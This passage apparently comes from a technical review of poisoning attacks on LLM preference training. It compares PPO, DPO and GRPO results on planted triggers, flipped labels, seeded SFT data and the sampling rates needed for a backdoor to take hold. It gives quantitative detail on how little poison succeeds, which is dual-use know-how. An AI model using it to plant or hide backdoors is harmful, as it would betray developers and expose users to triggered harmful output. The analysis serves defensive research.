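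Rando and Tramèr mention a simpler precaution for teams of annotators, which is to have one person write each prompt and another rank the responses. If 5% of annotators are malicious and the developer pairs annotators at random, attackers would write 5% of the prompts, but other attackers would label only 5% of those, or 0.25% of the dataset. Honest annotators would label the rest and mark the safer response as better despite the trigger, which teaches the reward model to ignore the trigger. The triggered prompts could still appear in PPO training, but the reward model would favor refusing them.

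## How often the behavior must be sampled

An attacker who cannot influence the training prompts depends on how often the policy already produces the target behavior. The two views on reachability differ on rates of a few percent or less.

From 24 poisoning attacks, Baumgärtner and colleagues inferred that an attacker who can corrupt only the reward model would probably need a clean policy that already mentions the target, with the sentiment the attacker wants, in more than 5.3% of its samples. A threshold this high would protect many targets, since few companies come up in one answer out of twenty. But several of their own attacks succeeded when the clean policy's rate was well below 5.3%.

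### Twenty-four attacks on one policy

Baumgärtner and colleagues chose six targets (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) and tried to make a policy speak well of each one and, in separate runs, badly. They used the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data, which has about 44,000 pairs, and Stanford Human Preferences, which has 349,000 pairs on 39,000 Reddit questions, with preferences labeled by votes.

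PaLM 2, a Google language model, wrote the poisoned replies by editing the replies that people had preferred to mention the target. The mention often had nothing to do with the question. When the researchers left out the added pairs that penalized mentions with the wrong attitude, the reward models favored almost any mention of the target, kind or unkind. The poisoned and unpoisoned reward models were both about 72% accurate on clean pairs.

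The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model. Baumgärtner and colleagues fine-tuned it for one epoch on the preferred replies, then ran three rounds of best-of-32 training against a poisoned 3-billion-parameter reward model. They called an attack successful if the share of test prompts that produced the wanted kind of mention rose over the rounds and reached at least 10% at the end. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded.

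The table shows nine of them. The reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it scored a poisoned reply above the reply people had preferred. The last column applies the best-of-n recursion from the section on rarity to the starting rate.

| Attack | Reward model accuracy | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 1 by the recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees, favorable, helpfulness data | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% | 63.5% |
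| Planned Parenthood, hostile, helpfulness data | 91.9% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| Antifa, hostile, helpfulness data | 82.8% | 1.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% | 55.7% | 45.9% |
| Coca-Cola, hostile, helpfulness data | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% | 22.7% |
| Pfizer, hostile, helpfulness data | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 17.5% |
| Pfizer, favorable, Reddit data | 94.6% | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% | practically 100% |
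| Pfizer, hostile, Reddit data | 91.1% | 9.7% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
| Shell, hostile, Reddit data | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 82.5% |
| Coca-Cola, favorable, Reddit data | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 64.7% |

All six favorable attacks on the helpfulness data ended above 99%, so the policy praised the target in nearly every answer. Hostile attacks were harder. They account for five of the six failures, and the most successful one ended at 75.2%.

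### Where the 5.3% comes from

All twelve attacks with a starting rate above 5.3% succeeded, as did six of the twelve that started at or below it. The 5.3% figure is only the highest starting rate among the failures, and it comes from a single run, the hostile attack on Shell with the Reddit data. No run started between 5.3% and 7.9%.

There is some evidence that an attacker can be fairly confident of success above the line, though twelve successes are not many. If one in five such attacks failed, a streak of twelve successes would still occur about 7% of the time. There is no evidence that a developer is safe below the line. Attacks that started at 1.9%, 2.4% and 3.1% ended at 55.7%, 75.2% and 99.7%, respectively. The hostile attack on Coca-Cola started at 0.8%, and its rate was still nearly tripling in the last round.

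The threshold also depends on the dataset. On the helpfulness data, every attack that started at 0.8% or more succeeded, and only the two that started at 0.3% and 0.6% failed. On the Reddit data, attacks that started at 2.7%, 3.2%, 3.8% and 5.3% failed, while one that started at 3.0% succeeded. With the same policy and training method, the threshold would be about 0.6% on the helpfulness data and 5.3% on the Reddit data.

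Both figures are imprecise. The helpfulness data has 2,354 test prompts, so 0.6% and 0.8% differ by about five replies. The figures also depend on PaLM 2's classification of each mention as favorable or hostile, which matched the researchers' labels only 80% of the time for hostile attacks on the helpfulness data.

### What the percentages measure

Baumgärtner and colleagues describe the 5.3% as a share of the policy's samples after SFT. But they describe the plotted percentages and the table's final-round figures as shares of top-ranked replies, meaning the one reply out of 32 that the poisoned reward model scored highest. If the "after SFT" figures are also for top-ranked replies, the policy's real sampling rate was lower, because the reward model had already selected for mentions.

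The sampling rate could be much lower than the rate among top-ranked replies. With a perfect reward model, a policy that produced the wanted mention in only 0.17% of its samples would have it in 5.3% of its top-ranked replies. If the reward model's scores didn't depend on mentions, the sampling rate would also be 5.3%. The actual sampling rate would lie between these two values.

The SFT data suggests that the figures are for top-ranked replies. Poisoned replies made up 2.3% of the helpfulness examples, but five of the six favorable attacks on that dataset have starting rates between 7.9% and 13.9%, three to six times as high. A model that imitates its training data should mention the target about as often as the data does. Selection by the reward model would explain the excess. A developer who samples single responses from a clean policy and compares the result with 5.3% may therefore be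 using a threshold up to 30 times too high.

The comparison with the recursion does not depend on which description is right. The policy learns to imitate the top-ranked replies, so the behavior's share of those replies in one round becomes its sampling rate in the next. Each column should therefore follow from the previous one by the same formula.

### Why the rates grew more slowly than the recursion

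In every row that had room to grow, the behavior grew less than the recursion predicted. One way to measure the shortfall is by the number of candidates that would have produced the observed growth if the reward model had been perfect. For the six favorable attacks on the helpfulness data, this number was 7 to 11 in the first round, although the reward model chose among 32 responses. For the hostile attack on Shell with the Reddit data, it was 1.3, so selection had almost no effect.

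Errors in the reward model explain much of this. A response is selected only if it beats 31 others, so a reward model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly can still select an ordinary response over one with a mention. If the 31 comparisons were independent, a single mention would win them all with probability $0.95^{31}$, or about 20%. Random selection would pick it 1 time in 32, so the reward model would multiply the mention rate by about 6.5. In the first round, the favorable attacks on the helpfulness data multiplied the mention rate by 5.1 to 7.0, with reward models that were 94% to 97% accurate.

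By the same calculation, a mention is selected more often than chance only if the pairwise accuracy is above about 89%, because $0.89^{31}$ is close to 1/32. The comparisons are not independent, since a response that beats one rival tends to beat others too, so the real threshold should be lower. It is still well above the 50% at which a reward model begins to favor mentions.

Growth would also slow if mentions fit only certain prompts. The hostile attack on Pfizer with the Reddit data doubled its rate in the first round and then stayed at 18% to 19%, whereas the recursion predicts nearly 100%. The favorable attack on refugees went from 8.1% to 25.0% and then rose slowly to 33.9%. Rates would level off far below 100% if the mention could win only on some questions and had already won on most of those.

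Some rates fell. By Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula, light optimization makes a feature rarer if the policy's responses with that feature score lower on average than those without it. A reward model could easily score the policy's responses this way and still pass Baumgärtner and colleagues' accuracy test, because the test used replies written by PaLM 2, not by the policy.

### Sampling rate or reward model

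Baumgärtner and colleagues drew a second line, at a reward model accuracy of 82.8%. Three of the four attacks with reward models below it failed. The fourth, the hostile attack on Coca-Cola, succeeded, reaching 11.2% with an accuracy of 71.4%. Of the 20 attacks at or above the line, 17 succeeded. This line sorts 20 of the 24 attacks correctly, compared with 18 for the 5.3% line, but the researchers drew both lines after seeing the results.

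The effects of starting rate and reward model strength are hard to separate in these data, because the four attacks with the weakest reward models also had low starting rates, between 0.3% and 2.7%. If the starting rates are for top-ranked replies, they also partly depend on the reward model.

The most important failure happened because the reward model did not score hostile mentions of Shell far enough above the policy's other responses, not because there were too few samples. If 5.3% of the top-ranked replies to the 39,000 Reddit training prompts were hostile to Shell, the first round of fine-tuning included about 2,000 such replies, yet the rate barely moved. The run that set the 5.3% line is therefore weak evidence that a behavior has to be common before a policy can learn it.

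The starting rate and the reward model's measured accuracy don't fully explain the results. The favorable attack on refugees (helpfulness data) started at 3.1% with a reward model that was 95.4% accurate, and ended at 99.7%. The favorable attack on Coca-Cola (Reddit data) started at 3.2% with a reward model that was 94.0% accurate, but ended at only 6.1%.

The reward models' preferences before poisoning suggest a reason. The model for the Reddit data already preferred PaLM 2's edited replies to the originals in 65% of pairs, compared with 22% for the helpfulness data. Poisoning raised these figures to 90% and 88%. Part of the high accuracy on the Reddit data must therefore come from something other than the target, perhaps PaLM 2's writing style. That part gives no advantage to the policy's responses that mention the target, because the policy writes all its responses in its own style.

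A further test fits this account. When Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target with a similar name, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola, the poisoned reward models still preferred the edited replies in 75% of the Reddit pairs and 64% of the helpfulness pairs. The Reddit data also had a smaller share of poisoned pairs, 1% against 4.6% in the helpfulness data, which may have weakened the preference for the target itself.

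Their re-ranking test separates the two factors more cleanly because it holds the responses fixed. They used a clean reward model to choose the best of every 32 responses from the poisoned policies. After SFT and after the first round, it chose few responses that mentioned the target, although such responses were available and the poisoned reward model preferred them. It did not choose them often until most of the candidates mentioned the target. So a sampling rate that is high enough with a poisoned reward model can be far too low with a clean one. The researchers recommend taking the SFT data and the reward model's data from different sources, or at least getting the reward model's data from a trusted source. However, they did not fine-tune on the clean reward model's choices, so the test covers only one selection step, not a whole run.

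Baumgärtner and colleagues put poisoned replies in the SFT data in all 24 runs, so their statement about an attacker who can poison only the reward model is an extrapolation. It could be wrong in either direction. Half of the attacks at or below the line succeeded, so a mention rate well below 5.3% might be enough for a clean policy. But the poisoned SFT data scattered mentions over unrelated questions, whereas a clean policy would mostly name Coca-Cola when someone asks about drinks, so the same average rate would leave less room to grow. The failed reward-only attack by Sanderson and colleagues doesn't locate a threshold either, since their policy almost never showed the wanted behavior.

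### Counting rewarded responses

More recent experiments with GRPO, which measured thresholds more carefully, suggest that the number of rewarded responses in a run matters more than their rate. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a second language model as the only judge. Such judges accept some worthless answers, such as a single bracket, as correct. The flaw is accidental, but it rewards a fixed output feature just as a poisoned reward model does.

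Before each run, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy gave each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates by 256, the number of responses per training step, to get the exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded responses of that kind in the first step. The policy naturally gave only 19 worthless answers across all 14 kinds in 174,760 responses, which was too few to study, so they used SFT to raise the rate of each kind to a chosen level.

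Answers that the judge wrongly accepted came to dominate training in 12 of 21 such runs on hard problems. In all 12, the first kind of answer to dominate was the one with the highest exposure, which is the policy's sampling rate multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate. The acceptance rate alone would have predicted this kind in 6 runs, and the sampling rate alone in 2. This is good evidence for multiplying the two rates instead of setting a separate threshold for each, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did.

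No kind of answer took over from an exposure below 1.92, the level at which 0.75% of responses earn the unintended reward. The highest exposure reached that level in 13 of the 21 runs on hard problems. A takeover occurred in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other 8. If the judge always accepted the answer, sampling it in 0.75% of responses would be enough to reach that level.

That figure applies to runs of 300 steps. The time to takeover was almost exactly inversely proportional to the exposure. The growth equation gives the same relationship between the delay and the starting rate. Each kind of answer had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took over. If the relationship held for longer runs, the threshold for a 3,000-step run would be about 0.08% of responses. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, and some other behavior could take over first in a longer run.

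The threshold also depends on how well the other responses score. On easy problems, worthless answers with exposures of up to 9.4 never took over, even though the judges accepted such answers about as often as they did on hard problems. The judges accepted 61% to 67% of all responses to easy problems and 19% to 23% of those to hard ones. GRPO gives little weight to a reward that most of the group receives, and an accepted worthless answer carried about 2.6 times as much weight on the hard problems. An attacker's bonus should likewise have the most effect on prompts where ordinary responses earn low scores.

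Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) counted something slightly different in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a player sometimes has to give up on a familiar tool and try another. They wrote all the training games themselves, so they could make this switch as rare as they liked and calculate its probability exactly. They then trained the models with a version of GRPO that rewards only winning and does not divide by the spread of scores.

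Their predictor was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. Over 400 runs, about 35 such groups gave even odds of learning the switch, about 10 gave odds of one in ten, and about 80 gave nine in ten. For a group size of $G$, a run of $M$ groups, and a behavior that succeeds with probability $p$ per attempt, the expected number is

$$M\,\big[1-(1-p)^G\big].$$

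This explains a result that seemed to show a minimum sampling rate for learning. When the switch appeared in 1 of every 232 relevant decisions in the training games, no run learned it on the normal budget of 102,400 attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave the same models four or eight times the budget, with the switch rate unchanged, and 15 of 20 runs learned it, against a prediction of 15.1. On the normal budget, training had reduced the switch's probability by between a quarter and a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards.

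The formula also counts a group only once, however many successes it contains. With the total number of attempts fixed, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. *SimHack* had found that more samples per prompt sped up reward hacking, but its comparison increased the total number of samples, so the two findings are compatible.

A run that samples a million responses in groups of eight would contain 35 successful groups if the behavior started at about 3.5 in 100,000. That rate is less than a thousandth of 5.3%. The figure of 35 can't be assumed to hold for a large model with a learned reward, because the models tested had at most 85 million parameters and their reward never made a mistake. Changing the learning rate, the optimizer or the model size moved the threshold, but in twelve such variations the count of successful groups was still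 what predicted the outcome.

This makes the stricter floors in the literature look too high. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a floor of about $1/K$ for GRPO with $K$ samples per prompt, because a correct solution much rarer than that probably goes unsampled, gets no reward and cannot recover. That floor applies to one solution to one prompt. With eight samples per prompt, $1/K$ is 12.5%, but Lyu and colleagues saw answers take over from around 1%, because the same answer could earn a reward on thousands of different prompts. An attack that rewards a certain reply to only one prompt would face something closer to the $1/K$ floor.

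In single-task experiments, learning can fail abruptly at low rates. In the film-line experiment by Clay and colleagues, the model that began at 3.5% made no visible progress for about 40 steps before it learned the line. A smaller model rose from 0.31% to 0.71%, still nowhere near learning the line. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes an agent that had to press colored buttons in the right order. With one passcode, the policy already succeeded 60% of the time, and GRPO took it to 100% within eight updates. With another, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the rate stayed at zero.

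Any such threshold is imprecise because results vary by chance between runs. Deng and colleagues used the median takeover step from five runs of a recipe to predict the median from five more runs of the same recipe. The average error was 23.5%. A developer who tests a recipe once and sees no takeover has therefore learned little about a behavior near the threshold.

### What a developer can measure beforehand

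A developer can sample the policy before reinforcement learning and count how often a suspicious behavior appears. If it never appears, the count still gives an upper limit on the rate. The chance of seeing nothing in $n$ samples, $(1-p)^n$, falls below 5% when

$$p > 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 10,000 clean samples, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. A training run of a million responses could still contain about 300 examples, far more than the 35 successful groups that gave Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models even odds. Three rounds of best-of-32 with a perfect reward model would raise a rate of 0.03% to 0.95%, then 26%, then nearly 100%. The final rate would be around 14% if selection were only as effective as choosing among 8 responses, which is about what the favorable attacks on the helpfulness data achieved. Baumgärtner and colleagues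 would still count 14% as a success.

A developer who wants to limit the expected number of examples to $h$ in a run of $N$ responses needs $3N/h$ clean samples. In a million-response run, keeping that number below 35 takes about 86,000 clean samples, less than a tenth as many as the run generates. Keeping it below one takes three million, three times as many as the run generates.

Lyu and colleagues show that a modest sample can be enough for a short run. They drew 4,000 responses for each policy and type of problem. If a kind of answer never appeared in those 4,000, its rate was below 0.075% with 95% confidence. Its exposure was therefore at most 0.19, a tenth of the lowest exposure from which any answer took over. A sample of this size was enough because the whole run had only 76,800 responses.

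The main difficulty is knowing what to count. Lyu and colleagues had a list of 14 known patterns, but someone who poisons a reward model does not publish the feature, and searching the samples for praise of Coca-Cola won't reveal praise of Shell. The developer can search saved samples again whenever a new suspicion arises, but checking many features at once weakens the guarantee. For 95% confidence in the limits for 1,000 features together, the developer must replace the 3 in $3/n$ with $\ln(20{,}000)$, or about 9.9. With 10,000 clean samples, any one feature could then still appear in nearly 1,000 of a million responses.

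The measurement is even weaker when the behavior depends on a trigger in the prompt. If 5% of the training prompts contain an unknown trigger, a random 10,000 samples include only about 500 responses to triggered prompts. If none of the samples show the behavior, that limits its rate on triggered prompts only to 0.6%. Sampling responses to prompts from another source would miss the trigger.

A developer can read the probability of a fixed word or phrase directly from a language model, without waiting for it to appear in a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such probabilities to forecast behavior that never occurs in the evaluation, by extrapolating from the prompts with the highest probabilities to a larger set of prompts. Extrapolating with a log-normal distribution greatly underestimated how many prompts would cross a dangerous level, while fitting only the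 upper tail did much better. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar theory to estimate the chance that the worst of $n$ new prompts exceeds a given risk.

Both methods deal with questions that users ask a finished model, but they could help with behavior that is concentrated on a few training prompts. Suppose a policy names a company in half of its responses to one prompt in 100,000 and nowhere else. A sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing that prompt. Such concentrated behavior is of little use to an attacker who needs it on ordinary prompts, but it would matter to one whose bonus applies only to that kind of question.

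These measurements have to come from the policy that enters reinforcement learning, after its last stage of supervised training, because that training can change how often the policy produces the behavior. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, 2,000 poisoned replies among 39,000 SFT examples were enough to produce some starting rates near 30%.

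## Supplying the behavior through other training data

If the policy never produces the target behavior, an attacker can try to teach it first through SFT examples that show it. The policy will then start producing the behavior, and a corrupted reward can reinforce it. Raising the behavior's sampling rate this way is called seeding.

### Why a few examples can be enough

The one-feature model from the case against unsampled behavior shows how cheap seeding is. The policy shows the behavior with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$. Suppose that a share $q$ of the SFT examples shows it. The average loss is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, and gradient descent gives

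$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\eta\,(q-p).$$

In reinforcement learning, the update to $\theta$ has a factor of $p$ because the policy must sample the behavior before the reward can affect $\theta$. That factor is absent when other training data supplies the behavior. While $p$ is far below $q$, $\theta$ rises at a steady rate, and $p$ reaches half of $q$ after about $\ln(q/p_0)/(\eta q)$ updates.

With $q=2\%$ and $\eta=1$, SFT raises a behavior's probability from one in a million to 1% in about 500 updates. By the growth equation with $\eta\Delta=1$, takeoff follows about 100 updates later. Without the SFT examples, takeoff would need about a million updates. If the behavior started a thousand times rarer, SFT would need only about 350 more updates, while reinforcement learning alone would need about a billion in total.

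SFT stops raising $p$ once it matches the behavior's rate in the data, so an attacker who wants the policy to name a company in 2% of all answers has to put the name in about 2% of the examples. With a prompt trigger, the attacker needs far fewer examples. If every example with the trigger shows the behavior, $q$ is 100% on triggered prompts, even when those examples are a tiny part of the dataset.

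### Two attacks that fail separately and succeed together

Sanderson and colleagues tested seeding on Llama-3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data had 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison a refusal example, they added a short, ordinary sentence to the request as a trigger and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. They give the SFT poisoning rate as a share of the refusal examples, so their 2% means 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the SFT data. With those 90 examples, the policy complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and still refused almost all of those that didn't.

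They then added the same trigger to up to 10% of the pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data, flipped the labels on those pairs, trained reward models on the data, and ran PPO on the same prompts. To measure success, they inspected the final policy's responses to 250 held-out harmful requests and counted how many complied, treating nonsense as a failure.

With poisoned SFT data and a clean reward model, the success rate fell to near zero after PPO for all four models. With clean SFT data and a reward model poisoned at 5%, it never rose. When both were poisoned, it rose sharply in the three larger models. About 23 poisoned SFT examples (0.5%) gave a success rate similar to that from 90 examples, although using 90 led to more harmful answers. Sanderson and colleagues also crossed the two poisoning rates in a grid. The caption names Qwen3-1.7B, which they otherwise describe as entirely resistant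 to this attack, so the grid probably shows one of the larger models.

The combination works because seeding gives PPO many more compliant responses to reward. At 5% poisoning, about 2,130 of the PPO prompts contain the trigger. A policy that complies with 90% of them earns the poisoned reward about 1,900 times in one pass. Without seeding, compliance was close to zero. Even if the policy had refused all 250 test requests, its true compliance rate could have been as high as 1.2%, which would give about 25 rewarded responses. The seeded count may be lower than 1,900, because the test requests came from the same collection as the SFT refusals, and the policy may comply less often with Anthropic's prompts.

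The result is weaker evidence for amplification than for reachability. If a policy already complies 90% of the time after the trigger, the reward only has to avoid training the behavior away. To test amplification, Sanderson and colleagues would have to seed the policy so that it complies around 1% of the time after the trigger, then see whether PPO raised that rate.

Seeding was also not sufficient for every model. Qwen3-1.7B still showed no sign of the backdoor after PPO with 2% of its refusal examples and 10% of its preference pairs poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to the model's small capacity, but the same model learned the backdoor easily through DPO, so it could represent the behavior. If its reward model was equally small, the reward model may have failed to learn a preference that reverses when the trigger appears.

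### What clean training removes

Clean PPO removed the seeded backdoor, which is surprising because a clean preference dataset contains no triggered prompts. The policy therefore had no chance to sample the backdoor and be penalized for it. In *Malice in Agentland*, by contrast, a planted backdoor survived GRPO on ordinary tasks almost unchanged.

The difference probably comes from what the clean training taught. In the two-parameter model from the section on training prompts, ordinary and triggered requests share the term $a$. Training that rewards refusals lowers $a$, which also lowers the logit for triggered requests, even if no prompt contains the trigger. The tasks in *Malice in Agentland* did nothing to discourage the planted behavior.

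Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that the backdoor reappears when they poison the later stage too. But in those runs the later stage was poisoned from the start, so the backdoor may never have gone away. A better test is to train on clean data first and then poison a stage after that.

The test put Llama-3 8B and Qwen3-8B through poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then PPO with a reward model poisoned at 5%. Clean DPO suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward did not bring it back. When the DPO data was poisoned instead of the SFT data, the backdoor lasted through PPO. The backdoor behavior therefore has to be present in the policy's responses when PPO begins, and any trace of it left in the parameters after clean DPO isn't enough.

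### Attackers who do not share a trigger

Sanderson and colleagues describe a danger from several attackers, each of whom seems harmless alone, and call this the single-attacker illusion. But in the combinations that succeeded, a single attacker used the same trigger at both stages. In a separate experiment on Llama-3 8B, they gave each stage its own trigger, as two attackers unaware of each other would.

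They poisoned 1% of the refusal examples with one trigger, and either 1% of the DPO pairs or 3% of the reward model's pairs with a second trigger. A clean reward model then scored the responses, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

After DPO, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. With both triggers in the prompt, the scores were about the same as with the DPO trigger alone. After PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the other trigger had almost no effect.

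The sampling argument predicts the PPO result. The poisoned SFT examples make compliance common after one trigger, but the poisoned reward applies after the other, where the policy still refuses. Two independent attackers therefore barely help each other. The mismatch between triggers may not be the only reason for the failure, because this experiment also used a lower reward poisoning rate than the successful runs, 3% instead of 5%.

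### The attack that worked without a separate seed

Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor through PPO by poisoning 5% of the same harmlessness data. Reward poisoning alone failed at that rate for Sanderson and colleagues. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned their SFT data, which would make their attack a seeded one. They state in a footnote that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but they report no results from such a run.

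In a related experiment, they trained 7-billion-parameter models by SFT alone on data with 5% and 10% poisoning and found no backdoor that carried over to unseen prompts and topics. They take this as evidence that the backdoor generalizes because of reinforcement learning.

The SFT test result is weaker evidence that the SFT data didn't seed the policy. Rando and Tramèr evaluated their PPO models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If they tested the SFT models the same way, a policy that complied with a fifth of triggered requests when sampled could still have refused nearly all of them in the test. PPO samples responses during training, so those occasional compliant answers would appear and earn the reward.

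Rando and Tramèr's poisoned examples were also milder. They only swapped which of two existing responses counted as better, and the worse response in that dataset is often evasive or slightly rude. Sanderson and colleagues wrote responses that fully complied with a dangerous request, and 90 of these gave them a success rate above 90%. Rando and Tramèr had over 2,000 poisoned examples at 5%, but because these were milder, the poisoned SFT data may have taught their policy only a little of the behavior.

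The other explanation is that their policy didn't need a seed because it hadn't learned to refuse reliably before PPO. Clean SFT data would have stopped the attack if the poisoned SFT examples were necessary. But if the policy already complied often enough by itself, the developer would also have needed to teach refusal before PPO, as Sanderson and colleagues did. Repeating the 5% attack with clean SFT data, and sampling the policy's responses to triggered prompts before PPO, would show which explanation is correct.

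### Preference training without sampling

DPO is a useful comparison because it trains on the same preference pairs but never samples from the policy. If sampling protects a policy from a poisoned reward, an attacker should need less poison under DPO.

Sanderson and colleagues found this in experiments that used the same preference data and trigger for both methods. The attack failed under PPO with 5% of the reward model's data poisoned, while DPO had a 100% success rate with 2% of the pairs poisoned and clean SFT data. The table shows their DPO results on Qwen3-1.7B. Its counts of poisoned examples assume that they used all of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs.

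| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Poisoned examples in total | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | about 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | about 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | about 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two stages additive under DPO and compare attacks by adding up the percentages. They note that a "greater total budget" of 2.5%, in the last row, does worse than 1.5% split the other way. But the percentages are of datasets of very different sizes. The last row has fewer poisoned examples than the row above it, so its lower success rate is unsurprising. Counting examples also makes seeding look more efficient, because the split attack beat DPO poisoning alone with about 30% fewer poisoned examples.

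Seeding helps under DPO for a different reason than under PPO. DPO can raise the probability of a response that the policy never writes, but the rarer the response is at the start, the more DPO has to raise it. Going from one in 10,000 to one half takes a shift of 9.2 in log-odds, and going from 1% to one half takes 4.6. A behavior that is 100 times rarer therefore needs about twice the shift under DPO, whereas under the growth equation it takes 100 times as long to learn.

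### Brand names that the clean model almost never uses

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, provide broader evidence that DPO doesn't depend on the starting rate the way on-policy training does. They poisoned 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's full preference dataset, leaving the SFT data clean. In each poisoned pair, they added a common short question to the prompt as a trigger and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the preferred response to mention a chosen company, person or topic. They trained 21 models with DPO and compared how often each mentioned the target after the trigger with how often a clean model did.

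| Target | Llama-3-8B: clean mentions in 8,552 responses | Llama-3-8B: increase after poisoning | Qwen1.5-14B: clean mentions in 8,552 responses | Qwen1.5-14B: increase after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 36 | 86.1 points | 33 | 82.9 points |
| Immigration | 11 | 64.1 points | 15 | 82.3 points |
| Tesla | 5 | 5.6 points | 2 | 64.8 points |
| Starbucks | 1 | 14.3 points | 0 | 97.5 points |

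Fu and colleagues suggest that how often the clean model mentions a target may partly explain why some targets are easier than others. The Llama results loosely fit this explanation, but Qwen's easiest target was Starbucks, which the clean model never mentioned and the poisoned model mentioned in almost every triggered response.

The failures under DPO also have a different cause. Llama-3-8B hardly learned to mention Tesla after the common question, but when Fu and colleagues replaced the question with an out-of-place phrase about saving energy, the increase in mentions went from 5.6 to 93.6 points. Mentions of Tesla were equally rare in both cases before training, so the difficulty must have been in tying them to a trigger that ordinary users also type.

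The starting rate still matters somewhat. When Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with it. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the line starts at a mention rate of 0.06%, almost exactly the clean rate, and each additional 1% of poisoned pairs multiplies the mention rate by about 4.2. The fit is crude. For Qwen1.5-14B, the equivalent line predicts a mention rate of 6.5% at 3% poisoning, a tenth of what they measured.

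They also moved the attack to the SFT stage, which raised the average increase over the four targets from 3.6 to 86.4 points in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and from 42.5 to 95.3 points in Llama-3-8B. Examples to imitate thus plant a behavior more effectively than preference pairs, even when neither requires sampling.

### Half a percent against four percent

The most quoted comparison between DPO and PPO comes from Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the harmlessness data is enough to make a DPO-trained model behave harmfully when triggered, while PPO requires at least 4%. They didn't run PPO themselves and took the 4% figure from Rando and Tramèr's work.

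A malicious annotator alone could not carry out the 0.5% attack, because it requires both the dataset and the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model by DPO on clean data and used it to score every pair by how strongly the model had learned to prefer the better response. They then flipped the labels on the highest-scoring pairs and added the trigger. The chosen pairs also transferred poorly between models, as the pairs chosen for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with those chosen for the two other models tested.

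With pairs chosen at random, as in Rando and Tramèr's main experiments, DPO needed a poisoning rate of 4% to 5%. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's triggered responses from 1 to 5 after five epochs of training. Random poisoning scored 2.26 at a rate of 0.5% and 3.43 at 4%, while selected pairs scored 3.42 at 0.5%. DPO and PPO therefore differ little when both use random pairs, and the eightfold gap comes from selecting the pairs. Even with selected pairs, the attack was much weaker on Mistral 7B at 0.5%, where the harm measured with a clean reward model was about a quarter of that at 4%.

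The methods still differ in how much it helps to select which pairs to poison. Rando and Tramèr tried a similar idea, poisoning the pairs with the largest reward gap, and found it about as effective on the reward model as random poisoning. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO is harder to attack efficiently because it has two levels of learning, first a reward model and then a policy.

Yang and colleagues give a mathematical version of this distinction. For any differentiable policy, flipping a label in DPO changes the policy's gradient by exactly $\beta$ times the gradient of $\log(p_c/p_r)$, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities that the policy gives to the responses chosen and rejected before the flip. With a separate reward model, the flip changes the reward model's gradient in a similar way, and the policy changes only through a later stage of optimization. That later stage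 is why Yang and colleagues warn that an error in the reward doesn't determine the final policy. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments show that the starting policy matters too, since the same rate of reward poisoning had opposite outcomes with and without a seed.

### What the comparison can't separate

Even within Sanderson and colleagues' study, DPO and PPO differ in more than sampling. They trained all the parameters under DPO but only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) under PPO. The constant $\beta$, which limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, was 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower $\beta$ makes DPO easier to poison. However, the two constants aren't on the same scale, because PPO's also depends on the size of the reward. PPO also relies on a reward model, which may learn the reversed preference only partially.

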